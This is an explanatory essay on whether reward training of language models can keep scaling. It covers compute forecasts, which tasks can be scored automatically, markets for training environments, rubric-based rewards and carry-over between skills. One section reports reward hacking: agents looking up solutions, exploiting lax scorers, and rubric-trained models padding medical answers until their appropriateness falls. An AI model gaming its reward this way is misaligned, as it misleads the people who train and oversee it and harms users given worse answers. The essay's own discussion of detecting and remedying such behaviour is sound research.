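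The predicted ceiling depends just as much on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual formula for pre-training, to the first half of their largest run, and it predicted a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours changed the prediction to 74%. An S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% with or without those hours, and the run leveled off near 65%.

Cheng and colleagues met the same problem in October 2026. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus about 5,000 programming problems. An S-shaped curve and a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale) fitted the results about equally well. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The straight line better predicted the run on mathematics alone, while the S-shaped curve better predicted the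 mixed run, which bent toward a ceiling. Predictions for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas approximate the same process over a short stretch. So a straight line on a lab's chart is poor evidence that there is no ceiling, and an S-shaped fit is equally poor evidence that there is one unless the run has already begun to flatten.

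### Better base models make reward training go further

Khatri and colleagues kept the base model fixed within each run. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because small models can learn it with little compute and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so the researchers measured how much the models improved with each tenfold increase in reward training.

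Models that predicted human games better after pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reward training, and models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reward training. A language model with a billion parameters, pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern in mathematics.

If this holds for much larger models, Ord's exchange rate is not fixed, because each improvement in pre-training would make the next round of reward training more productive. Developers would also remain dependent on pre-training, which Ord believed had stalled. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) suggests that it had not stalled, at least at Meta, where a new pre-training recipe matched the capabilities of the company's previous model with less than a tenth of the compute.

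Shen and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a training budget between pre-training and reward training. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share for reward training rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, extra pre-training helped more than extra reward training. These results measure success on the first attempt. When the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reward training added almost nothing, and more pre-training was often the better use of the budget.

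Meta published a more favourable curve. On its training tasks, the model's success rates in one attempt and within 16 attempts both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen. Meta did not say how much compute each step used, so the chart does not show how much compute the gains required.

Meta's results also weaken the claim that further gains must come from longer answers. Meta penalized its model for long reasoning during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as its answers grew longer again.

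Developers can also get more from a fixed amount of compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute available, then levels off. A developer with little compute should therefore cover more problems, with fewer attempts at each. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts hardly mattered between 8 and 32, but they did not test much larger batches.

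### How long a 10,000-fold increase would take

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times a year in 2023. If a laboratory's computing power grows at the same rate and reward training keeps a fixed share of it, the time needed for a 10,000-fold increase is:

ln(10,000) / ln(2.5) = 9.21 / 0.916 ≈ 10 years

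If scores rise by about 15 percentage points per tenfold increase, as on OpenAI's charts, one year of this growth would add about 6 points on a test like AIME. Several factors could shorten the wait, and one could make it much longer.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to a 10,000-fold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in new chip capacity, fixed share | 2.5 times | 10 |
| The same, but the share for reward training rises tenfold once | 2.5 times | 7.5 |
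| A laboratory that keeps growing as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 6.6 |
| Growth in new chip capacity, plus training that becomes 3 times cheaper each year | 7.5 times | 4.6 |
| A laboratory growing 4 times a year, plus the same savings | 12 times | 3.7 |
| Growth after funding stops rising | 1.4 times | 27 |

The fourfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI can outgrow the industry only for a while, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The share of compute that goes to reward training has a similar limit. Raising it from 5% to 50% saves two and a half years, and a developer can do that only once.

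Better methods make the largest difference. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the yearly saving from new techniques and better data at about a factor of three. That estimate covers model development in general, and reward training may improve faster or slower. Reward training is newer, so developers may still have easy savings to find. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest this, since they got their recipe by combining techniques that other teams had already published.

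Cheaper inference reduces only part of the cost of reward training. Generating attempts made up 44% of that cost for Xiaomi's larger MiMo model, so even if generation became free, the same budget would cover only 1.8 times as much training. Cheaper inference matters more after release. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would become affordable in about two years. But some of this fall comes from smaller models replacing larger ones, so it may not carry over to the hardest tasks, which only the largest models can do.

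The last row of the table follows *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post that forecasts compute growing about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, mostly because companies are spending more. Once they cannot raise spending further, growth would come only from better chips and would fall to about 1.4 times a year. On this forecast, the argument from cost becomes much stronger after 2028, and a developer that has not reached AGI by then would have to rely mainly on better methods.

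### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories rarely say how much of their compute goes to reward training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) collected the few available figures. The table also includes figures from Khatri and colleagues and from Ord.

| Model | Reward training compared with pre-training | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Less than 0.01% | Epoch AI's calculation from the technical report |
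| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Less than 1% | Chip-hours published by Nvidia |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues, from chip-hours |
| DeepSeek's R1 | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate of the calculations performed |
| xAI's Grok 4 | About 100% | Ord's reading of a chart in xAI's launch video |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models to imitate solutions from other reasoning models, which reduced the reward training they needed. The two DeepSeek figures cover different models and use different measures. Even so, the range is so wide that a model's test scores are a poor guide to how much reward training it has had.

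OpenAI's o3 had ten times as much reward training as o1, which came out only four months earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reward training but working to raise that to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that R1's reward training cost about $1 million, and Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on its larger MiMo model in 2026. These two open models may be a poor guide to spending at the richest laboratories.

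### How the forecasts of a slowdown have fared

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if reward training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute as a whole, which was about fourfold a year at that point, and progress in reasoning might slow too. Ord went further that year, predicting that reward training was close to its effective limit and that developers might be losing their ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

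The part about compute was probably right. Tenfold growth every few months is at least a thousandfold a year, and no company's supply of chips grows that fast. xAI's chart suggests that xAI had reached the crossover even before Ord wrote. Without newer disclosures, it is hard to tell whether or when other laboratories reached it.

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both kept rising fast in the year after Ord forecast a slowdown in capabilities. Ord had allowed for one or two more jumps, so one year of fast progress does not refute the forecast. But the prediction that progress would slow as soon as reward training became expensive has been wrong so far.

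Epoch AI had named a likely reason in advance. Better data and algorithms, more than compute, might have driven most of the progress in reasoning models. According to its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1, the first of these models, outperformed its likely predecessor because of a new training method, not a large increase in training compute. Meta's more efficient pre-training is a later example.

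The argument from cost therefore holds for repeating the same training with more chips. Progress would level off before AGI only if improvements in method also slowed down, and neither Ord's charts nor the fitted curves can predict that.

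## Which tasks can supply an automatic reward

More computing power helps reward training only if developers have tasks to train on, and every task needs a scorer. People who make the coverage argument expect that much important work will never have a good scorer. Whether they are right depends on what makes a task trainable and how far developers can change tasks to make them trainable.

### Degrees of checkability

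Whether a task can be checked is a matter of degree. Karpathy, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), says that how far an AI can practise a task depends on three conditions. The model must be able to start again (the environment is resettable), make many attempts (efficient) and get an automatic score for each one (rewardable).

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* turns this into a rule: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five properties that help:

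- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes and checks many solutions, has worked on this problem. Designing a new diet has almost none of the properties, because anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but testing whether it benefits people in general takes years. Some ordinary work is also slower to check than to do. For example, verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

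Developers can make a task more checkable by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones of the past decade had the first four properties. This fits the rule but is a weak test of it, because benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to check.

### Why computer use lagged behind coding

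In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must also be repeatable, or "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can try it in parallel from the same starting point. Karpathy's first two conditions largely overlap with this one, but Patel uses repeatability to explain why models improved more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing) than at coding.

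It is easy to check whether an order on the shopping site Etsy went through. But a thousand agents can't all practice the checkout on Amazon's live site, because Amazon will detect and block them. This is a serious obstacle because models need far more tries than a person, who might need only a few. Patel also attributes the difficulty to models seeing much less good visual material than text in pre-training, and to an hour of video taking up about a million tokens.

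OSWorld, a test of computer use from April 2024, shows how much trouble live websites cause. Its developers spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release. Users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, and a team of about ten people needed two months to fix them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that some sites blocked agents as robots or asked them to prove they were human, and that Speedtest.net removed an export function that one task required. It also describes mistakes in the scoring. For example, one task required double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the scorer accepted only one way of treating the blank line between them.

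The next version, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), runs on 31 websites that the developers host themselves, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so every attempt can begin from the same state. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, up from two minutes.

Scores on both versions have risen quickly. The table combines figures from XLANG Lab, *OSWorld 2.0*, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the benchmark tracker Steel.dev and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

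| Test | Date | Model | Full success | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with modified tasks and grading | 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
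| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% |

People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, and the best models have exceeded that score on short tasks. The later rows are harder to compare because the tasks, graders and settings differ. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline tasks of version 2.0 and 79.5% on those of version 2.1, so changes to the test or its settings may account for several points of the recent rise.

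Partial scores also make agents look more dependable than they are. Each OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent that passed each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the task 6% of the time. In the June tests, agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They rarely failed at clicking or typing. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

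Computer use is therefore a poor example of a permanent gap. Patel expected it to improve once developers could build accurate copies of common websites and programs. The recent scores are consistent with that, but they don't prove that the copies caused the improvement. In 2025, XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's o3 scored 23%, compared with 5% for the older GPT-4o, and suggested that better general reasoning helps even without training for computer use.

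### From a proof to a company

The five tasks below run from the easiest to train on to the hardest, judged by both speed of checking and ease of repetition.

| Task | Time to check | Repetition | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A proof in a formal language | Seconds or minutes | Unlimited | Whether the theorem was worth proving |
| A software feature | Minutes, if good tests exist | Unlimited copies of the project | Poor design, and faults outside the tests |
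| A web purchase | Seconds | Blocked on many live sites, easy on a copy | Differences between the copy and the real site |
| A court case | Months or years | One trial, perhaps an appeal | Whether the argument or the facts decided it |
| Building a company | Years | Once, in a market that keeps changing | The effects of luck and timing |

A purchase is quicker to check than a software feature but harder to repeat, so which of the two ranks higher depends on whether the developer has a copy of the website. Software tests run quickly, but they measure quality imperfectly. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

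In the last two tasks, results are slow and also too few to reveal modest improvements. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a new style of opening statement raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the lawyer would need about 1,600 trials with each style, which is more than any lawyer conducts. By comparison, one training step for Xiaomi's MiMo model includes about 25,000 attempts. Patel adds that a court case or a business can't be run again with a single decision changed, so it is hard to tell which decision mattered.

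A laboratory experiment takes longer to supply a reward than a web purchase but less time than a court case. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the cost of a single biology experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, and many experiments take days. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) By comparison, a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum. Companies such as Periodic Labs are building automated laboratories to supply rewards from real experiments, but each reward will still require materials and time.

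Reed argues that pre-training also helps less with such work. The internet holds vast amounts of actual code, but for most jobs it holds descriptions and advice. A model can read every article about negotiation without seeing many complete negotiations. Similarly, Reed found that Claude could write convincing advice about the card game Dominion but was not very good at playing it. Some of the necessary information doesn't exist until someone acts. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they have the chance to buy it, and a simulation can only provide an estimate.

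This objection is strongest for tasks that depend on how other people respond, such as winning an election or beating a market, and weaker for the routine parts of professions such as law. Lawyers spend much of their week on contracts, research and correspondence, which a colleague can judge within the hour. A model could learn most of that work without training on a verdict. People also become good lawyers after seeing far fewer than 1,600 trials, so the number of repetitions needed depends on how much the learner gets from each one.

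### The market for training environments

Building the missing copies and scorers has become an industry. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that build training environments. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. In a copy of Excel, it might have to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and a program would then compare the table with a reference solution.

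The industry first built automatic rewards for mathematics and coding. It has since expanded into office routines, such as filing expenses and updating customer records, which have clear results and which companies will pay to automate. So most of the tasks it covers already have a set procedure.

Developers can partly automate the production of coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from the software site GitHub. A language model writes the instructions for installing each program. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the original programmer's fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. This leaves about 21,000 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes. Another project, SWE-smith, uses a model to plant faults in working programs and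 keeps the faults that cause an existing test to fail.

Other environments need more human work. The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews and the estimates they collected.

| Item | Typical cost |
| --- | --- |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

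At these prices, a million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion to make, plus about $2.4 billion in computing power to train on. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI's 2026 spending on research computing is estimated at about $19 billion. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to stop the largest laboratories from training on Patel's "millions" of checkable tasks.

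Quality is a tighter limit. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Some buyers want proof that a task is possible, such as one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A researcher at one lab complained that many vendors use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

Lambert (2026), the first author of *Tülu 3*, made the same complaint in October in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert called the sector's average output "remarkably low-quality" and reported that countless researchers agree. Leading laboratories still see a clear return on what they buy, and Lambert thinks the faults can be fixed. If so, some of the gains from reward training have come despite poor material, and better environments could produce more with the same computing power.

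Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that laboratories will come to prefer fewer, better tasks. Mechanize sells such tasks and would benefit if this came true. But the prices support its reasoning, since saving $1,000 on a task makes little sense if the laboratory then wastes $2,400 of computing power on it.

Reed sees the same craftsmanship as a bad sign. According to Reed, an engineer at Mechanize spends about a week building an environment to correct one observed failure in a leading model. A thousand engineers working at that pace would make about 50,000 environments a year. How much that would help depends on whether each environment improves many related skills or corrects only one fault.

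### Turning expert judgement into a reward

Much professional work has no answer key, but experts can often describe what a good result contains. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early paper on using such descriptions to reward a model during training. For each task, experts write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The model writes several answers, and a second model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.

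*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for the reward:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here K is the number of criteria, w is the weight of each criterion, and s is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the model writes four answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
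| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks how old the child is | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to use fever medicine safely | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The average reward is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.15. GRPO therefore gives the answers normalized scores of +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37, and training proceeds as it would for a mathematics problem. If the reward had required all five criteria, every answer would have failed and the model would have learned nothing from them.

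Partial credit solved this problem in an experiment where a model searched documents and wrote an answer from them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that only about 6.5% of groups gave a useful signal when rewards were sparse. A denser reward based on search results alone gave plenty of signal but did not fix task performance. Of the rewards tested, only the one that also included criteria from subject experts improved the search at both depths measured.

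The researchers then had two other models grade the final answers without seeing the criteria. The gains held, which is better evidence than a rise in the training score, but the researchers tested a fairly narrow skill.

Much larger gains appear when the test uses the same type of score as the training. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a model answered questions about technical documents that it had not trained on. The base model earned 26.1% of the available reward, a version that had imitated worked answers earned 41.8%, and a version trained with GRPO on the grading criteria earned 71.7%. The model had not simply memorized answers, since the questions were new, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it learned to give better answers or just learned what the grader rewards.

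*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that used 402 prompts with about seven expert-checked criteria each. The grading cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. On a separate test of following instructions, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

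Written criteria also make the grader more accurate. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) found that they raised the accuracy of two Qwen graders by about 6.5 points on RewardBench2, which tests whether a model can pick out the better answer. With them, the smaller grader scored 80.9%, higher than a version of the same model specially trained as a grader.

A model can also grade its own attempts. This makes sense where checking is easier than doing, as when the model can rerun a calculation or look up a fact. It is much less promising for questions of judgement. A model that doesn't ask the child's age when it should may miss the same omission when grading its answer. In Epoch's hand-graded tests, models also rated their own output above better work by people, and training on those ratings would strengthen that bias.

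Models have nevertheless improved quickly in recent months on work that people judge. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects, the best score was 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is evidence that models are still improving on at least some work that a program can't grade. Anthropic's figures don't separate the effect of training on judged work from the effects of better base models or carry-over from checkable tasks.

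### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. It can happen whether the checker is a program or a model. A coding agent may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the project. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a driving route can also pass if the scorer checks only the places along the way. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year.

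A common problem with expert criteria is that a weighted sum rewards an answer for including more. An answer to the worried parent that asks ten questions, lists every possible danger and explains every medicine might earn full marks but leave the parent with no idea what to do next.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medical consultations. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage (how much of the required content the answers included) by five points, but appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its level before training. The same happened with two model sizes and in every repeated run.

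Two outside graders then compared answers from before and after training without seeing any criteria. One chose the answer from before training in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other did so in nearly all of them. A grader from the same family as the training grader also showed a decline, but a smaller one. A developer who tests a model with a grader closely related to the one used in training will therefore tend to underestimate the damage.

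Rubrics seem easier to exploit when more of their criteria reward including something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 90% of the main set of criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and about 9% for leaving something out. The same patterns appeared in a weaker form on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions where the shares were 76% and 23%. This fits the explanation that models exploit criteria by adding material, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

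A grader's biases do more harm than random errors. If a grader gets one result in five wrong at random, good answers still pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so training still favours good answers, but more slowly. If the grader passes any answer with a confident tone and neat headings, training makes those features more common, and further training makes the problem worse. Model graders have such biases, and the model being trained has thousands of attempts to find them.

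The damage may not show at first, because the easiest way to raise a score early in training is often to write better answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes earlier research on reward models, which learn to predict what people will prefer. In that research, a more reliable measure of quality began to fall after a certain amount of training against such a model.

*Rubric Dropout* uses two graders to look for this point. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger one from a different model family score the same answers to unfamiliar questions. The paper tracks the difference between the two scores and the number of criteria that the training grader accepts but the stronger one rejects. A widening difference is a sign that the model is learning to satisfy the training grader.

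### Better criteria and better graders

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the list keeps changing. The model might still learn to include everything that could appear on any list. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses that by adding precision, the share of an answer's content that was wanted, to the objective. The parent's ten questions would raise coverage, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes, but lower precision.

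The same paper describes how to choose a grader. The researchers had five candidates grade 40 medical answers, partly on whether each part of an answer was necessary and factually correct. They compared the candidates' judgements with the majority judgement of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. They then used a single grader for all their experiments, so differences between training methods could not come from differences between graders.

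Another approach is to use model graders as little as possible. In *OSWorld 2.0*, programs inspect the files and records that the agent leaves behind. Model graders supply only 11.5% of the total score, by answering yes-or-no questions such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement. The developers accept a question only after testing the grader on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar. This approach works well for office tasks, which leave plenty of evidence to check, but much less well for tasks like writing a strategy memo.

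Most of these safeguards are also easier to apply to a small model. Researchers can use GPT-6 Astra to check a small model's grader, but OpenAI has no stronger model to check the grader it uses to train Astra's successor. It can use several models from different companies, but these may miss the same errors. It can also pay experts, who are slow and sometimes disagree.

Training on expert criteria also can't show a model that the experts are mistaken, even when the grader applies the criteria perfectly. A rubric for a legal brief records what lawyers believe makes a brief persuasive. Training on it can bring a model close to the standard those lawyers can describe, which might be enough for most of the work that Legg's minimal AGI requires. By contrast, AlphaZero found openings that no expert would have put on a list, because its reward came from winning the game.

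Developers can reduce this problem by comparing the criteria with real outcomes, even if the outcomes arrive too slowly to train on. If highly rated briefs win no more often than others, the criteria need to change. But detecting a small difference in win rates takes thousands of cases, and law firms and courts hold most of those records, not AI laboratories.

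## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

Developers can build scorers for a lot of valuable work, but not all of it. Reward training could still lead to general intelligence if practice on checkable tasks also made models good at the rest.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks. Todd thinks people who predict a plateau confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He argues that the usual training techniques still work when checking is difficult, though they take longer, and that some skill carries over from easier-to-check tasks. Todd concedes that research judgement, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities, but still expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman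 at many hard-to-check tasks.

In a June 2026 reply to Anthropic, Toby Ord proposed the rival hypothesis that performance on hard-to-check tasks follows a different curve, which levels off at a lower point.

### Two curves that look alike at first

The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. For example, suppose scores on checkable tasks follow an S-shaped curve and now stand at 73%, while scores on hard-to-check tasks stand at 27%. The scores on hard-to-check tasks could be following the same curve two years behind, or a different curve that levels off at 40%.

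| Time | Checkable tasks | Hard-to-check tasks, two years behind | Hard-to-check tasks, ceiling of 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year ago | 50% | 12% | 17% |
| Now | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| In one year | 88% | 50% | 34% |
| In two years | 95% | 73% | 38% |

Todd's and Ord's hypotheses both fit rapid progress over the past year. After that, Todd's predicts even larger gains on hard-to-check tasks, with models doing as well on them by late 2028 as today's models do on checkable tasks. Ord's predicts gains that shrink each year. If the ceiling were 80% instead of 40%, two years might be too short to tell the two hypotheses apart.

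Depending on how skills carry over, untrained tasks could stay a fixed distance behind checkable ones or fall steadily further behind. Suppose each tenfold increase in practice on checkable tasks adds 15 points to the scores on those tasks. If an untrained task needs five times as much of this practice to reach the same score, it will always be about 10 points behind. With computing power growing 2.5 times a year, that is a delay of about 21 months. But if the untrained task gets only a fifth of each gain, it falls 12 points further behind with every tenfold increase. Low carry-over is therefore compatible with Todd's hypothesis if it only means that untrained tasks need a fixed multiple of the practice.

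### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

The most direct way to measure carry-over is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, using either imitation or rewards. The reward-trained versions did well in other subjects, while the versions trained by imitation often lost general abilities. The poor carry-over among published models may therefore come partly from imitation, which many developers use before or instead of reward training.

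A result from one family of models may not hold for another, though. Cheng, Huang and colleagues often saw opposite effects in Qwen and Gemma.

Carry-over also depends on what the base model learned in pre-training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems in six areas. The model readily improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pre-training data, when it was trained on other areas. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, it needed training in those areas. This fits the idea that reward training mostly brings out skills that are already present. A laboratory can expect more carry-over to subjects with a large written record than to those with little.

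Wang, Li and colleagues' results on invented algebra problems provide some evidence that skill at short tasks carries over to longer ones, but those problems specified every operation. A long project also requires deciding what to do next and noticing when the plan has stopped working.

In all of these experiments, the researchers mostly tested carry-over on other tasks with answer keys, which limits the results as evidence about hard-to-check work. Checking a calculation or abandoning a bad approach helps with any problem that has a definite answer, but it may help much less with deciding whether an essay is worth writing. The experiments also used small models and far less training than an AI lab would. The results make some carry-over likely, but the researchers measured almost nothing about its size on open-ended work.

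### Judging arguments without an answer key

Todd therefore relies on trends in large commercial models. One of the best examples is LMCA, a test from the non-profit Redwood Research that covers philosophical and similar arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 560 short texts, which each defend a position, and 1,461 objections to them, on subjects such as decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. Experts rated the objections, and the models have to predict the ratings, so the test can be scored without settling the underlying questions, on which philosophers disagree.

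According to Epoch AI, an LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because experts don't agree perfectly with one another, even an excellent judge would score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests into an index that has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. In August 2026 they loosely estimated that LMCA scores would start approaching their limit in about a year. Todd expects models to match experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028.

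Models look slightly better on the combined index than on LMCA alone. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and another 20% is multiple-choice questions about decision theory, of which Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. The remaining 20% tests consistency, for example whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, which a program can check. So 40% of this measure of conceptual reasoning is easy to score automatically. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of 91.

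One limit of LMCA is that a single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model may score well partly by predicting Cooper's standards. However, the developers did have four to six people rate about 50 arguments independently and then discuss them for seven or eight hours, and the people agreed with each other more than they did with models. A larger problem is that predicting ratings is different from producing a good new argument. The developers also have a method for testing argument writing, in which one model writes an argument and a second rates it, but the index does not yet include those scores.

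The results count against a strict version of the lower-ceiling hypothesis, in which models barely improve without a definite answer to aim at. They are less informative about whether skill carries over from checkable tasks. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* finds that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate such arguments, and proposes using the method to build reward models. Once developers train directly on expert ratings, a higher LMCA score will be weaker evidence that the skill came from training on mathematics or programming.

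### Research taste with a scorer

Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the last two. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as selecting data for pre-training. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them, so skill at programming matters less. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with the same coding agent and limits.

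Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with the best human attempt at each task. If the best human attempt needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

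Todd cites this acceleration as evidence that research taste is improving quickly. But the final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, and their growth did not speed up. The measures can differ this much because progress slows during an attempt, so a modest lead in score can correspond to a large lead in speed. If doubling the computing time adds only five points late in an attempt, a model that finishes ten points ahead of the expert could have matched the expert in a quarter of the time.

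A third measure has improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments before seeing the results. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will stay the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

The tasks are also much easier to check than most research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and a higher score always means a better result. To find out how much this helped, the researchers hid the scorer and the checking data in four of the tasks.

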